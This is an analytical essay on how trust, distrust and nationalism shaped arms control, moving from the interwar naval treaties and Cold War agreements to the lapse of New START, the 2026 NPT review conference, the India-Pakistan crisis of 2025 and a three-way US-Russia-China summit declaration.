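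In 1937, after the treaties had lapsed, Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, nearly twice the old size limit, behind screens that hid the yard. The Americans knew that Japan was building a battleship but learned its true size only towards the end of the war. Japan was no longer bound by the limits, so it broke no promise, but its success in hiding the ship's size suggests that the Admiralty was too confident that it would always spot a ship far over the limit.

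### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, its representative on a new United Nations atomic commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mining, and could inspect any country. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working, and no government could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating.

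Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed reversing the order, so that countries would ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and settle the controls afterwards. He also wanted to keep the veto. His plan would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing, while Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to open its territory when the Americans still had the bomb. In December the commission endorsed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

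BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* explains that such a radical plan became official policy because the bomb was spectacularly disruptive and the war had left a sense of rupture that made drastic ideas seem reasonable. But this did not make compliance any easier to check. Nobody could watch a closed country's laboratories from outside, the way the navies had watched each other's shipyards, and inspection alarmed the Americans too. Coe and Vaynman cite a 1951 report in which the CIA described inspection as the only way to be sure of Soviet compliance, but recommended restricting it to protect American secrets.

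Nationalism was present on both sides of the 1946 talks on international control of atomic energy. Soviet officials called international inspection an assault on sovereignty, and that summer the US Congress passed a law that stopped the government sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, its wartime partner. But nationalism probably wasn't the decisive obstacle to an agreement, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima and is unlikely to have accepted any plan that left him without a bomb.

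### From the Cuban missile crisis to SALT

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments again, and this time they sought more limited agreements. Over the next ten years they reached six that were narrow enough to work.

| Agreement | Main terms | How the parties checked |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | A direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow | Nothing to check beyond whether the line worked |
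| Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | No nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water | Each side's own detectors |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and states that have them promise not to help | International inspection of civil nuclear material in states without the weapons |
| Incidents at Sea agreement, May 1972 | Ships and aircraft avoid dangerous manoeuvres and mock attacks | Exchanges between the two navies and a yearly review |
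| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, May 1972 | Two defensive sites each, with 100 interceptors at each site (one site each from 1974) | Satellites and other remote means, which neither side may obstruct |
| SALT I interim agreement, May 1972 | A five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines | The same as for the ABM Treaty |

The 1963 test ban covered only nuclear tests that could be detected remotely. The American and Soviet governments had wanted to ban all tests, but small underground explosions could look like earthquakes. The Americans asked for at least seven inspections a year, and Nikita Khrushchev offered three at most because he thought the inspectors would spy. In July, negotiators left underground tests out and finished in under two weeks. The treaty reduced the fallout that had alarmed people in both countries, but each superpower went on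 to explode more devices underground than it had tested before the treaty.

To win over the American military chiefs to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, John F. Kennedy promised them a vigorous programme of underground testing. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. France and China, which saw the treaty as an attempt by the superpowers to keep smaller nations in their place, refused to sign.

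The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They wrote it while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union was arming. Neither wanted West Germany to have a bomb, and the Soviet Union would not agree to the treaty until the United States dropped a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet that West Germany would share. The inspectors went to other countries, so the superpowers risked none of their own secrets. Some West German conservatives compared it to the Treaty of Versailles. India called the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory, refused to sign and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

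SALT I, the outcome of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the Americans at 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviets at about 1,600. It began a series of limits that lasted until New START expired in February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*. Coe and Vaynman compare it with a similar freeze that Washington proposed without success in 1964. They argue that SALT I succeeded because satellites had improved enough by 1972 for each side to count the other's silos itself.

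The comparison has a serious flaw. In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have locked in Soviet inferiority. By 1972 the Soviets had caught up. American satellites had also been photographing Soviet missile sites since 1960, though less well than in 1972. Equality in missiles and better surveillance came at about the same time, and two cases are too few to separate their effects.

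The United States and the Soviet Union could use satellites to count each other's missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile, and SALT I did not limit warheads. Both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals grew through the 1970s. Navies had similarly stopped building battleships in the 1920s and competed in cruisers instead. When an agreement limits only the weapons that rivals can observe, they shift some of their effort to hidden ones.

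Detecting a violation did not always lead to a quick response. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar station near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that breached the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States protested but stayed in the treaty, and the Soviet Union admitted the breach only in 1989. The treaty survived because both sides still preferred it to a race in missile defences.

The Incidents at Sea agreement needed the least trust of all, because each navy could see for itself how the other behaved. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* had collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days, and no admiral wanted a captain's bravado to start a war. The agreement set no minimum distance between ships, so it left much to officers' judgement. The two navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when most other contacts had stopped.

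### From the war scare of 1983 to the INF Treaty

By 1983 the détente of the 1970s had collapsed. The Soviet Union had deployed a new mobile missile, the SS-20, which could hit all of western Europe. NATO planned to answer with 572 American missiles, some of which could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes. In March Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and two weeks later he announced a programme to defend the United States against missiles. Soviet intelligence officers already had orders to watch for signs of a surprise nuclear attack.

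On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course and killed all 269 people on board. Later that month a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that the alarm was false. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in eastern Europe on higher alert. On 23 November, as the first American missiles arrived in Europe, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF).

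Accounts differ on how close this came to war. An American intelligence review in 1990 took the Soviet fear seriously, while some historians who have worked in eastern European archives doubt that the leadership in Moscow expected an attack. The effect on Reagan is clearer. On 18 November he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that he ought to tell them nobody intended one. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about what ordinary Russian and American couples would have in common. This first change came from fear and a better guess about how the United States looked from Moscow. Soviet conduct had not yet improved, and Mikhail Gorbachev did not take power until March 1985.

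Gorbachev then took steps that would have put a state planning aggression at a disadvantage. In September 1986 his government agreed that foreign states could inspect military exercises on Soviet soil and that it could not refuse them. At the Reykjavik summit that October, he and Reagan came close to agreeing to abolish whole classes of nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over missile defence. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that a deal on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) wait for limits on missile defence. He also agreed to destroy about twice as many missiles as the Americans would.

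Inspection remained the hardest problem, because satellites could easily lose track of mobile missiles that moved at night. Coe and Vaynman describe how the first American proposal, for inspections "anytime, anywhere", failed because both sides objected to it. The Soviets thought it was a cover for spying. American officials eventually realised that they could not let Soviet inspectors roam through American factories, and the CIA recommended having no inspections. In the second round, the Americans proposed permanent monitoring at only one plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of a permitted one.

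Soviet leaders came to accept inspections without any new technology. According to the records that Coe and Vaynman cite, they concluded that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This fits the theory that inspections become acceptable when they reveal little of military value. But what a government considers dangerous to reveal depends partly on what it expects the other side to do with the information. Gorbachev's circle no longer expected an American attack, which must have made the inspectors look less threatening. Slightly greater trust therefore made verification possible, even though verification served to make up for a lack of trust.

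Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of these missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors checked the initial counts and watched the destruction. They could also visit declared sites at short notice up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. Each side could station inspectors outside one of the other's factories for up to 13 years, with American inspectors at Votkinsk in Russia and Soviet inspectors at Magna in Utah.

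Even then, neither government was sure of the other. Vaynman's book opens on 10 September 1987 with Reagan's advisers in a Miami hotel room, still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what Reagan's political weakness meant for American policy, after his party lost ground in the 1986 elections and a scandal broke over secret arms sales to Iran. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible.

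Vaynman argues that rivals sign no agreements when each is sure the other will cheat. When political upheaval in one country makes its rival less sure, an agreement with heavy inspection becomes worth the risk. States on good terms rely on informal understandings until the same kind of upheaval leads them to hedge with a written agreement and light monitoring. She tested this in her doctoral dissertation (Vaynman, 2014) on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. As she expected, changes of leader and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, and their effect on monitoring depended on the states' previous relationship.

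For enemies, becoming less certain of each other's intentions is much the same as gaining trust. A government that goes from 90% sure that a rival will cheat to 60% sure has raised its estimate of the chance of good faith from 10% to 40%. In the simple game based on Kydd's work, where an arms race is worth 1 to each state, a government that puts the chance of good faith at 10% will show restraint only if being caught unarmed is worth at least 0.89. At 40%, the threshold falls to 0.33. Inspectors who give early warning of cheating might plausibly raise the value of being caught unarmed to 0.33, but are unlikely to raise it to 0.89.

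Self-interest also explains much of the treaty. The Soviet economy was struggling, and the deal removed missiles that could strike the Soviet Union in exchange for missiles that could not reach the United States. It also closely resembled what Reagan had proposed in 1981, which suggests that it was mainly Soviet policy that had to change. That change required some trust as well as economic need, because a Soviet leader who believed the warnings of 1983 would not have let American inspectors live beside a missile factory.

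Nationalism did less harm in the United States and the Soviet Union than in Japan. Some American conservatives accused Reagan of naivety, but few voters could believe he was soft on communism, and the Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5. Gorbachev's critics were mostly generals. When a West German teenager landed a light aircraft beside Red Square in May 1987, Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace the defence minister. Trust grew faster after the treaty than before it. On a visit to Moscow in 1988, Reagan said his "evil empire" remark belonged to another time.

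### Smallpox and the Soviet arsenal

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox. The organisation stepped up the campaign in 1967 under an American doctor, Donald Henderson. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States paid for much of the work in west Africa. The last naturally occurring case appeared in Somalia in October 1977. Independent commissions declared a country free of the disease after two years of searching found no cases, and the WHO announced worldwide eradication in 1980.

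National pride may even have helped the campaign against smallpox, since each superpower wanted recognition from poorer countries. Neither could gain by letting the other fail. Smallpox leaves visible marks on its victims, and a government that hid cases mostly harmed its own people. These conditions rarely apply to weapons. While Soviet factories were supplying the vaccine, Soviet military laboratories were producing smallpox as a weapon, which breached the Biological Weapons Convention once it took effect in 1975.

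In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried and failed to overthrow Gorbachev, which raised doubts about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships. Gorbachev responded with similar measures eight days later. The two governments signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. Osgood had recommended a similar approach in 1962, and these measures probably removed more warheads from the field than any treaty until then. But without inspections, later American officials could not prove their suspicion that Russia had not fully carried them out.

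In December 1991 Congress let the Pentagon spend $400 million to help move, guard and dismantle Soviet weapons, through a programme named after senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Weeks earlier, opposition to aid for a former enemy had defeated a larger proposal. American officials could check how recipients used the money and equipment, but Russia kept them out of the plants where it assembled warheads. By the end of 1996 all the Soviet nuclear warheads left in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had gone to Russia.

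Some Ukrainian nationalists wanted to keep the weapons, or at least to get more for them. Ukraine settled for compensation and a promise from Russia, Britain and the United States to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014. Russia had ended most of the American programme in 2013 because its government no longer wanted to appear to need foreign help to guard its own weapons.

### How much distrust cooperation survives

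Rivals reached arms control agreements in 1922, 1963, 1968 and 1972 despite distrusting each other. They could observe most of what they limited, or they shared a common fear. Trust seems to have affected how much they agreed to. When distrust was deep, they limited only ships, silos and tests that they could observe from a distance. As distrust eased in the late 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into their bases, and in 1991 they were briefly willing to reduce their arsenals without any inspections.

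None of the favourable conditions guarantees a deal. The Baruch Plan failed despite the shock of Hiroshima. In 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, and Moscow hinted at a nuclear strike. A Chinese telephone operator reportedly refused to connect the Soviet prime minister to Mao Zedong. The two countries did not agree to reduce their border forces until the 1990s.

Comparisons of larger numbers of agreements give a similar picture. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) review past successes and failures in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* and conclude that success depends on how useful a weapon is compared with how horrible it seems, and on whether political conditions make control feasible. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* compares 22 agreements since the First World War to find which combinations of conditions were associated with failure. Limits on national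 forces failed more often when the parties were rival great powers. Agreements between such rivals that gave no role to an outside body also failed more often. The naval treaties fit both descriptions, but they lasted longer than most people in 1922 had reason to expect.

The effects of agreements may also fade. *Arms control agreements*, a quantitative study from the University of Rochester, finds that treaties held down military spending for about three years before the build-up resumed. The treaties it classes as "peace" treaties tended to have few serious disputes both before and after them, so calm relations were partly a cause of these treaties, not only a result.

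The INF Treaty is a clear example of arms control easing tension, contrary to the National Institute for Public Policy's (2025) claim that history does not support this hope. Other agreements are harder to judge because, according to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an agreement's purpose can change while it is in force, and so few Soviet documents are open that historians struggle to say which negotiations succeeded by Soviet leaders' own standards.

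### The agreements nobody made

The famous treaties are a poor sample of what happens when rivals arm, because failed talks leave fewer traces than successful ones and many governments never talk. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) compares the Soviet-American race with a 19th-century naval race between Britain and France. Neither Britain nor France attempted arms diplomacy, so their race would be missing from a list of treaties or failed proposals.

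Studying only the rivals who reached agreements can lead to the wrong conclusion about distrust. Suppose 20 of 200 deeply distrustful pairs of rivals reach an agreement, as do 10 of 20 moderately trusting pairs. The deeply distrustful pairs succeed 10% of the time and the others 50%, but the deeply distrustful pairs account for two-thirds of the agreements. A historian who studies only the agreements may therefore conclude that distrust hardly matters.

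Researchers have built several datasets of agreements, but they disagree about what to count. In June 2024, the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* project at Uppsala University released a database of agreements since 1817, which it extended a year later. The database holds 128 agreements (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026), while Vaynman counts about 225. Her count starts a century earlier, but much of the gap must come from different definitions.

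Agreements that governments sign but never ratify are hard to classify in any count of successful cooperation. The best-known case is SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979. The Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan and the Senate never voted on the treaty, but both sides largely kept to its limits until 1986. A dataset that requires ratification would still record it as a failure.

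Kreps, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, lists every agreement that governments have proposed since 1945, including those that never took effect, such as the Baruch Plan. The list omits arms races in which nobody proposed an agreement. The University of Tübingen's data on confidence-building measures include the years when a pair of rivals agreed on nothing. But these rivalries were not always arms races, and some confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, do not limit arms.

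These datasets start from agreements or rivalries, not arms races, so none gives the share of arms races that produced an agreement. To calculate it, a researcher would have to define arms races without regard to how they ended, list them all, and search for talks as well as treaties. Coe and Vaynman give only a sense of scale. The contests they study, from the interwar years, the Cold War and Iraq, account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, and most weapons remained unlimited in all of them.

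Lists of agreements also miss unwritten restraint. Friendly states often need no treaty, so a count of treaties understates how much trust contributes to peace. Enemies have kept unwritten limits too. The United States used no nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, where it fought governments that the Soviet Union was arming, even though no agreement forbade it.

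## Nationalism, mistrust and nuclear weapons

Nationalism and mistrust could make nuclear war more likely by leading more governments to build nuclear weapons, ending limits on existing arsenals, or making a crisis harder to stop. Nationalism seems to have influenced a few decisions to build the bomb. It played a smaller and less direct part in the end of New START, and its effects on the 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan were mixed.

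### Why leaders build the bomb

Most countries that could build nuclear weapons have chosen not to. The political scientist Jacques Hymans counts a country as capable if it has the necessary industry, electricity, uranium and trained engineers. In *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), he finds that only about one in five capable countries had built the bomb. In his book *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), he therefore asks why any country builds nuclear weapons at all.

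Hymans argues that the consequences of building a bomb are too uncertain for leaders to decide by weighing advantages and disadvantages. In 1965 Stephen Cohen, an American researcher in India, listed 34 arguments about the bomb he had heard among the Indian elite, many of which contradicted each other. Some people thought a bomb would deter attack, others thought it would invite one, and both sides claimed their policy would raise India's prestige. Most leaders facing this choice are too unsure to go ahead. Hymans thinks those who go ahead are "oppositional nationalists", who see their nation as naturally at odds with an enemy and at least that enemy's equal. They see the bomb as urgent because they are afraid, and are proud enough of their country to feel confident it can handle one.

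India is probably his best case. It lost a war to China in 1962 and set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in 1974, but no Indian government openly tested weapons until Atal Bihari Vajpayee's Hindu nationalist party took power in March 1998. According to an article from Smith College, Vajpayee told his team within weeks that "there was no need for much thought", and the tests followed in May. But P. V. Narasimha Rao, a prime minister from the rival Congress party, had prepared a test in 1995 and held back after American satellites spotted the work. The worldwide test ban completed in 1996 also gave Indian scientists a reason to hurry, whoever was in office.

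Hymans gives the decisive role in France to Pierre Mendès France, the prime minister who authorised secret weapons work in 1954. He is better known for ending the French war in Indochina, so an oppositional nationalist need not be hawkish in general. Argentina's military rulers in the 1970s, by contrast, had pride but no enemy they feared. They built up an independent nuclear industry, and many foreigners assumed they wanted the bomb, but Hymans reports that they considered it a "strategic absurdity".

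Hymans analysed 30 years of foreign policy speeches by Australian prime ministers, scoring how much each leader felt Australia had in common with important foreign countries and how highly he ranked Australia against them. The two who scored as oppositional nationalists were John Gorton, the only one of the prime ministers who tried to get a bomb, and William McMahon, who tried to stop him.

Hymans calls Gorton's score a striking success for the method, though he accepts that speeches are only one indicator. The result is less striking given that Australia had six prime ministers between 1945 and 1975, not counting caretakers, so picking two at random would have included Gorton one time in three. Leaders also tailor speeches to their audience. The theory would be more convincing if researchers scored leaders in many countries before anyone knew those leaders' decisions about nuclear weapons.

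Realists argue more simply that countries build the bomb when they face a dangerous enemy and have no reliable ally. This fits Pakistan well. In 1998, Nawaz Sharif's government tested its own weapons 17 days after India's first tests of that year, and almost any Pakistani leader would have been under pressure to do the same. Hymans objects that threats do not explain why France built the bomb and West Germany did not, or why India tested in 1998 and not in 1968. He also argues that realists should expect every capable country to build one, because an ally may later become an enemy. A realist can answer that a threatened government may have good reason to wait, because a weapons programme takes years and may provoke an attack before it succeeds, as Iraq found when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981.

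Etel Solingen looks instead at domestic economics. In *Nuclear Logics* she argues that politicians who depend on foreign trade and investment avoid the bomb because it would jeopardize both, while those who want to close the economy have less to lose. Her theory explains the contrast between South Korea and North Korea better than a theory based on threats, since both countries have faced serious threats. It fits India less well, because India had been opening its economy for seven years when it tested nuclear weapons. *Divining Nuclear Intentions*, a review essay in *International Security*, places both books at the forefront of research on proliferation, a field in which forecasts rarely rest on evidence.

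The explanations overlap. A politician who wants to shut out the world is often a nationalist, and fear of an enemy usually has some basis. Nationalism alone does not seem to be enough to lead a state to build nuclear weapons, as Argentina shows. It matters most when a leader already has an enemy and the means to build a weapon.

### American allies and the bomb

American allies began to discuss nuclear weapons more openly in 2025. In March, while Washington was withholding arms and intelligence from Ukraine, the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should consider options involving nuclear weapons. Friedrich Merz, soon to be German chancellor, proposed talks with Britain and France about extending their nuclear protection. In South Korean polls, about three-quarters of respondents wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. In December an official in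 the Japanese prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons, and the government responded that its policy against them had not changed.

Nationalism in these countries explains little of this. Tusk is a centrist who once presided over the European Council, and Merz has spent his career supporting the alliance with Washington. Both leaders had become less sure that the United States would defend their countries. If nationalism is to blame, it is mainly American nationalism, which has made allies doubt a promise of protection that kept several of them from building nuclear weapons. Nationalism can therefore create dangerous mistrust between allies as well as between rivals.

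Allies have had such doubts before. Throughout the Cold War, strategists asked whether an American president would risk an attack on New York to defend Berlin, yet West Germany never built a bomb. Hymans recounts that some forecasts in the 1970s predicted as many as 35 nuclear powers by the end of the 1980s. Talk of building a bomb is a poor predictor of which countries will do so. South Korea, for example, depends on exports and runs its reactors on imported uranium, so sanctions imposed in response to a bomb could do it great harm.

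Most of the European debate has also been about French and British weapons rather than new national arsenals. Relying on French and British weapons would not add nuclear powers, but it would increase the number of warheads. Britain and France have both announced increases in their arsenals (European Council on Foreign Relations, *From declaration to feasibility*, 2026).

### The end of New START

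New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and let each side make up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them restart, complaining that Western sanctions prevented its own inspectors from travelling. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He accused the West of seeking Russia's defeat and of helping Ukraine attack the bases of its nuclear bombers, but his government promised to stay within the limits.

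The two governments had already used the one extension the treaty allowed, so once it expired on 5 February 2026 they could preserve its limits only through a new treaty or an informal promise. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too. Donald Trump at first called this a good idea. But he turned the offer down, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) by Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports limits on weapons. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted a new kind of arms control that included China.

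Mistrust explains the loss of inspections fairly well. Once Russia was at war with a country the United States was arming, Russian generals had an obvious reason to keep American officers away from their bomber bases. To the extent that nationalist beliefs led Putin to invade Ukraine, they also helped end the inspections, which the pandemic had already interrupted.

China has more than 600 nuclear warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* (2026). The Pentagon projected in 2025 that China's stockpile would grow to 1,000 by the end of the decade, according to Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026).

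A third arsenal can make limits on warheads impossible even if no state becomes less trusting. Suppose the United States wants to deploy at least as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants at least as many as the United States. Both can be satisfied only if China deploys none. If the United States and Russia each had 1,550 warheads and China deployed 500, the United States would go to 2,050 and Russia would match it. The United States would then need 2,550, and each further round would add another 500.

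However, the American demand in this example depends on a judgement about intentions and on what the warheads are for. The United States needs to match both countries together only if it expects them to fight as allies, or expects one to take advantage of an American war with the other. A government that wants to be able to destroy its enemies' missiles needs more warheads whenever they build more, but one that only wants to be able to retaliate against cities can rely on submarines, which are hard to find. It then has much less reason to add warheads in response to Chinese missiles.

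The problem is also smaller for launchers than for warheads. The European Council on Foreign Relations cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China is unlikely to exceed New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it fills every launcher it has. All three countries could therefore accept that limit without China cutting anything, although the limit might not last without inspections.

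The growth of China's arsenal was a real obstacle to a long-term treaty but a weaker reason to refuse a one-year promise, because China could not have come close to matching the American or Russian arsenal in a year. Mistrust of Russia was a better reason. American officials would have been relying on limits that no inspector had checked for almost six years, and satellites could not count the warheads inside the missiles.

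American plans for missile defence add to the difficulty. In May 2026 China and Russia jointly objected to Golden Dome, Trump's planned system of interceptors, as Wang reports in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability* (2026). Washington presents the system as purely defensive, but a government with a few hundred missiles may fear that the United States could destroy most of them in a first strike and shoot down the rest. The obvious response is to build more missiles. This is another example of the security dilemma, which would arise even under leaders who were not nationalists.

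The talks that might have eased these problems had mostly stopped for other reasons. Washington ended its discussions of nuclear stability with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine. China met American officials about arms control in November 2023 and then declined to continue, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Washington and Beijing each stopped talking to punish the other country over a separate dispute, not because they had caught it cheating on nuclear weapons. A government can do this however much it trusts the other's promises about missiles.

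### Nuclear tests and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The dispute over nuclear testing is hard to settle because neither trust nor verification is available. American officials accuse China of carrying out a nuclear explosion in June 2020 equal to about 10 tons of conventional explosive, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The Hiroshima bomb was roughly 1,500 times as powerful. A 10-ton blast is very hard to identify from a distance, so neither country can easily prove its case.

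American and Chinese visits to each other's test sites could help. CNN reported in October 2026 that the Trump administration had discussed reciprocal visits and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. Chinese officials denied making the proposal. Two days after the report, Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, repeated the accusation against China at the United Nations and argued that the test ban treaty could not be verified. Diplomats who heard him called the presentation confrontational. Yeaw's technical argument about small explosions has some merit, but it also supports holding the visits. Accusing China in public probably made them harder to arrange.

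In May 2026 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document at their five-yearly review, for the third time in a row. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, offered four drafts, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). In *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the British institute Chatham House mainly blames the conflict over Iran. Governments could not agree on a paragraph that addressed Iran's breaches of the treaty and said it should never acquire nuclear weapons. The United States had insisted on the paragraph, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty* (2026). Viet then asked members to agree only on improving the review procedure, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too.

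The argument over Iran was more a conflict of interests than a misunderstanding. Russia and China's refusal to agree even on procedure is a worse sign, because they would have given up very little by agreeing. But they may simply have been supporting Iran.

Before the conference, Viet warned that the treaty might lose its credibility if the conference failed again, and afterwards he called the result "disastrous", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The treaty remains in force with 191 parties. Hymans would expect less damage than Viet does. He points out that most countries able to build the bomb were already doing without it before the mid-1970s, when the treaty and its inspections began to carry much weight, so the treaty mostly confirmed choices that leaders had made for their own reasons. He does worry that when the nuclear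 powers ignore their promises to disarm, they suggest to other countries that the bomb is worth having.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them Hindu tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Six days before the attack, Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, had given a speech stressing the differences between Muslims and Hindus and calling Kashmir his country's jugular vein. After the attack India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, promised to pursue the killers and their backers to the ends of the earth. He made the promise at a rally in Bihar, a state that would vote later that year, and it made it hard for him to do nothing.

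India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir on 7 May. It said it had attacked militant camps and avoided military targets. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft, and both sides then attacked each other with drones and missiles. On 10 May India hit air bases across Pakistan, including one in Rawalpindi close to the headquarters of the organisation that guards Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

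Pakistan's military announced the same morning that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister soon denied that any meeting was planned. The announcement may have been meant to warn India or to make the United States intervene, and the denial let Pakistan back down from it. American officials were calling both governments, and by evening the two countries had agreed to stop fighting. There is no public evidence that either country prepared a nuclear weapon for use.

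Nationalist politics raised the pressure to fight. Indian television channels broadcast false reports that the navy had attacked Karachi. After India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced the ceasefire, Indian nationalists directed so much abuse at him that he locked his social media account. A politician who saw this would learn that stopping a war can be politically damaging.

But nationalism also made it easier to stop fighting. Each government told its people that it had won, and most of them believed it. Modi could point to India's strikes, and Pakistan's generals to the Indian aircraft they had shot down. The fighting also restored the reputation of Pakistan's army, which had been unpopular since the imprisonment of the former prime minister Imran Khan. Both sides could celebrate after four days of fighting with a disputed result, but they might not have been able to after a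 longer war.

Earlier crises give mixed evidence on how much the governing party mattered. In 2008 gunmen from Pakistan killed 166 people in Mumbai, and a Congress government did not retaliate militarily. Modi has retaliated three times, with raids just across the line dividing Kashmir in 2016, an air strike inside Pakistan in 2019 and much wider attacks in 2025. The difference may reflect nationalism, but Vajpayee, Hymans's example of an oppositional nationalist, massed troops on the border for months after an attack on the Indian parliament in 2001 and then withdrew them without fighting. India had also acquired more accurate missiles by 2025, which a Congress government might have used too.

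The next crisis could start closer to nuclear war. On 12 May Modi said India had only paused its operations and would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail". If another attack occurs, Indian voters will expect a response at least as strong as the last one, and Pakistani commanders know it. They may decide to disperse their nuclear weapons early, which Indian officers could mistake for preparations to use them. Some safeguards have survived the mistrust. The two armies arranged the ceasefire over an existing hotline, and in January 2026 the governments exchanged their annual lists of nuclear sites they have promised not to attack.

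### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for about 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China, in the first meeting of all three countries' leaders. They issued a four-point declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They promised to work for reform of the United Nations and to increase supplies of refined fuel, and they told the International Criminal Court not to abuse its powers. They also repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The three governments published nearly identical versions of the declaration. Ozimek found that they differed mainly in the order of the leaders' names.

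They set no date for the dialogue and described no steps towards limiting their arsenals. Kimball calls the nuclear part useful but "woefully insufficient". He notes that the same three countries, with Britain and France, said the same thing about nuclear war in January 2022 and went further by naming a world without nuclear weapons as their goal. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. The five have also met to discuss nuclear matters since 2010, most recently in October 2026, without any concrete result on arms control.

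Putin seemed to expect little from the declaration, telling reporters that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for saying that formal nuclear talks would begin, either with the United States alone or among all three countries, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). He said the summit might still bring a detailed discussion closer. A week after the summit, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said that diplomats would continue the work but had not planned separate three-way consultations on nuclear risks, according to Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026).

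The summit declaration does not mention another possible agreement, a joint promise by Russia, China and the United States to restrict artificial intelligence in their nuclear arsenals. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three governments were discussing it.

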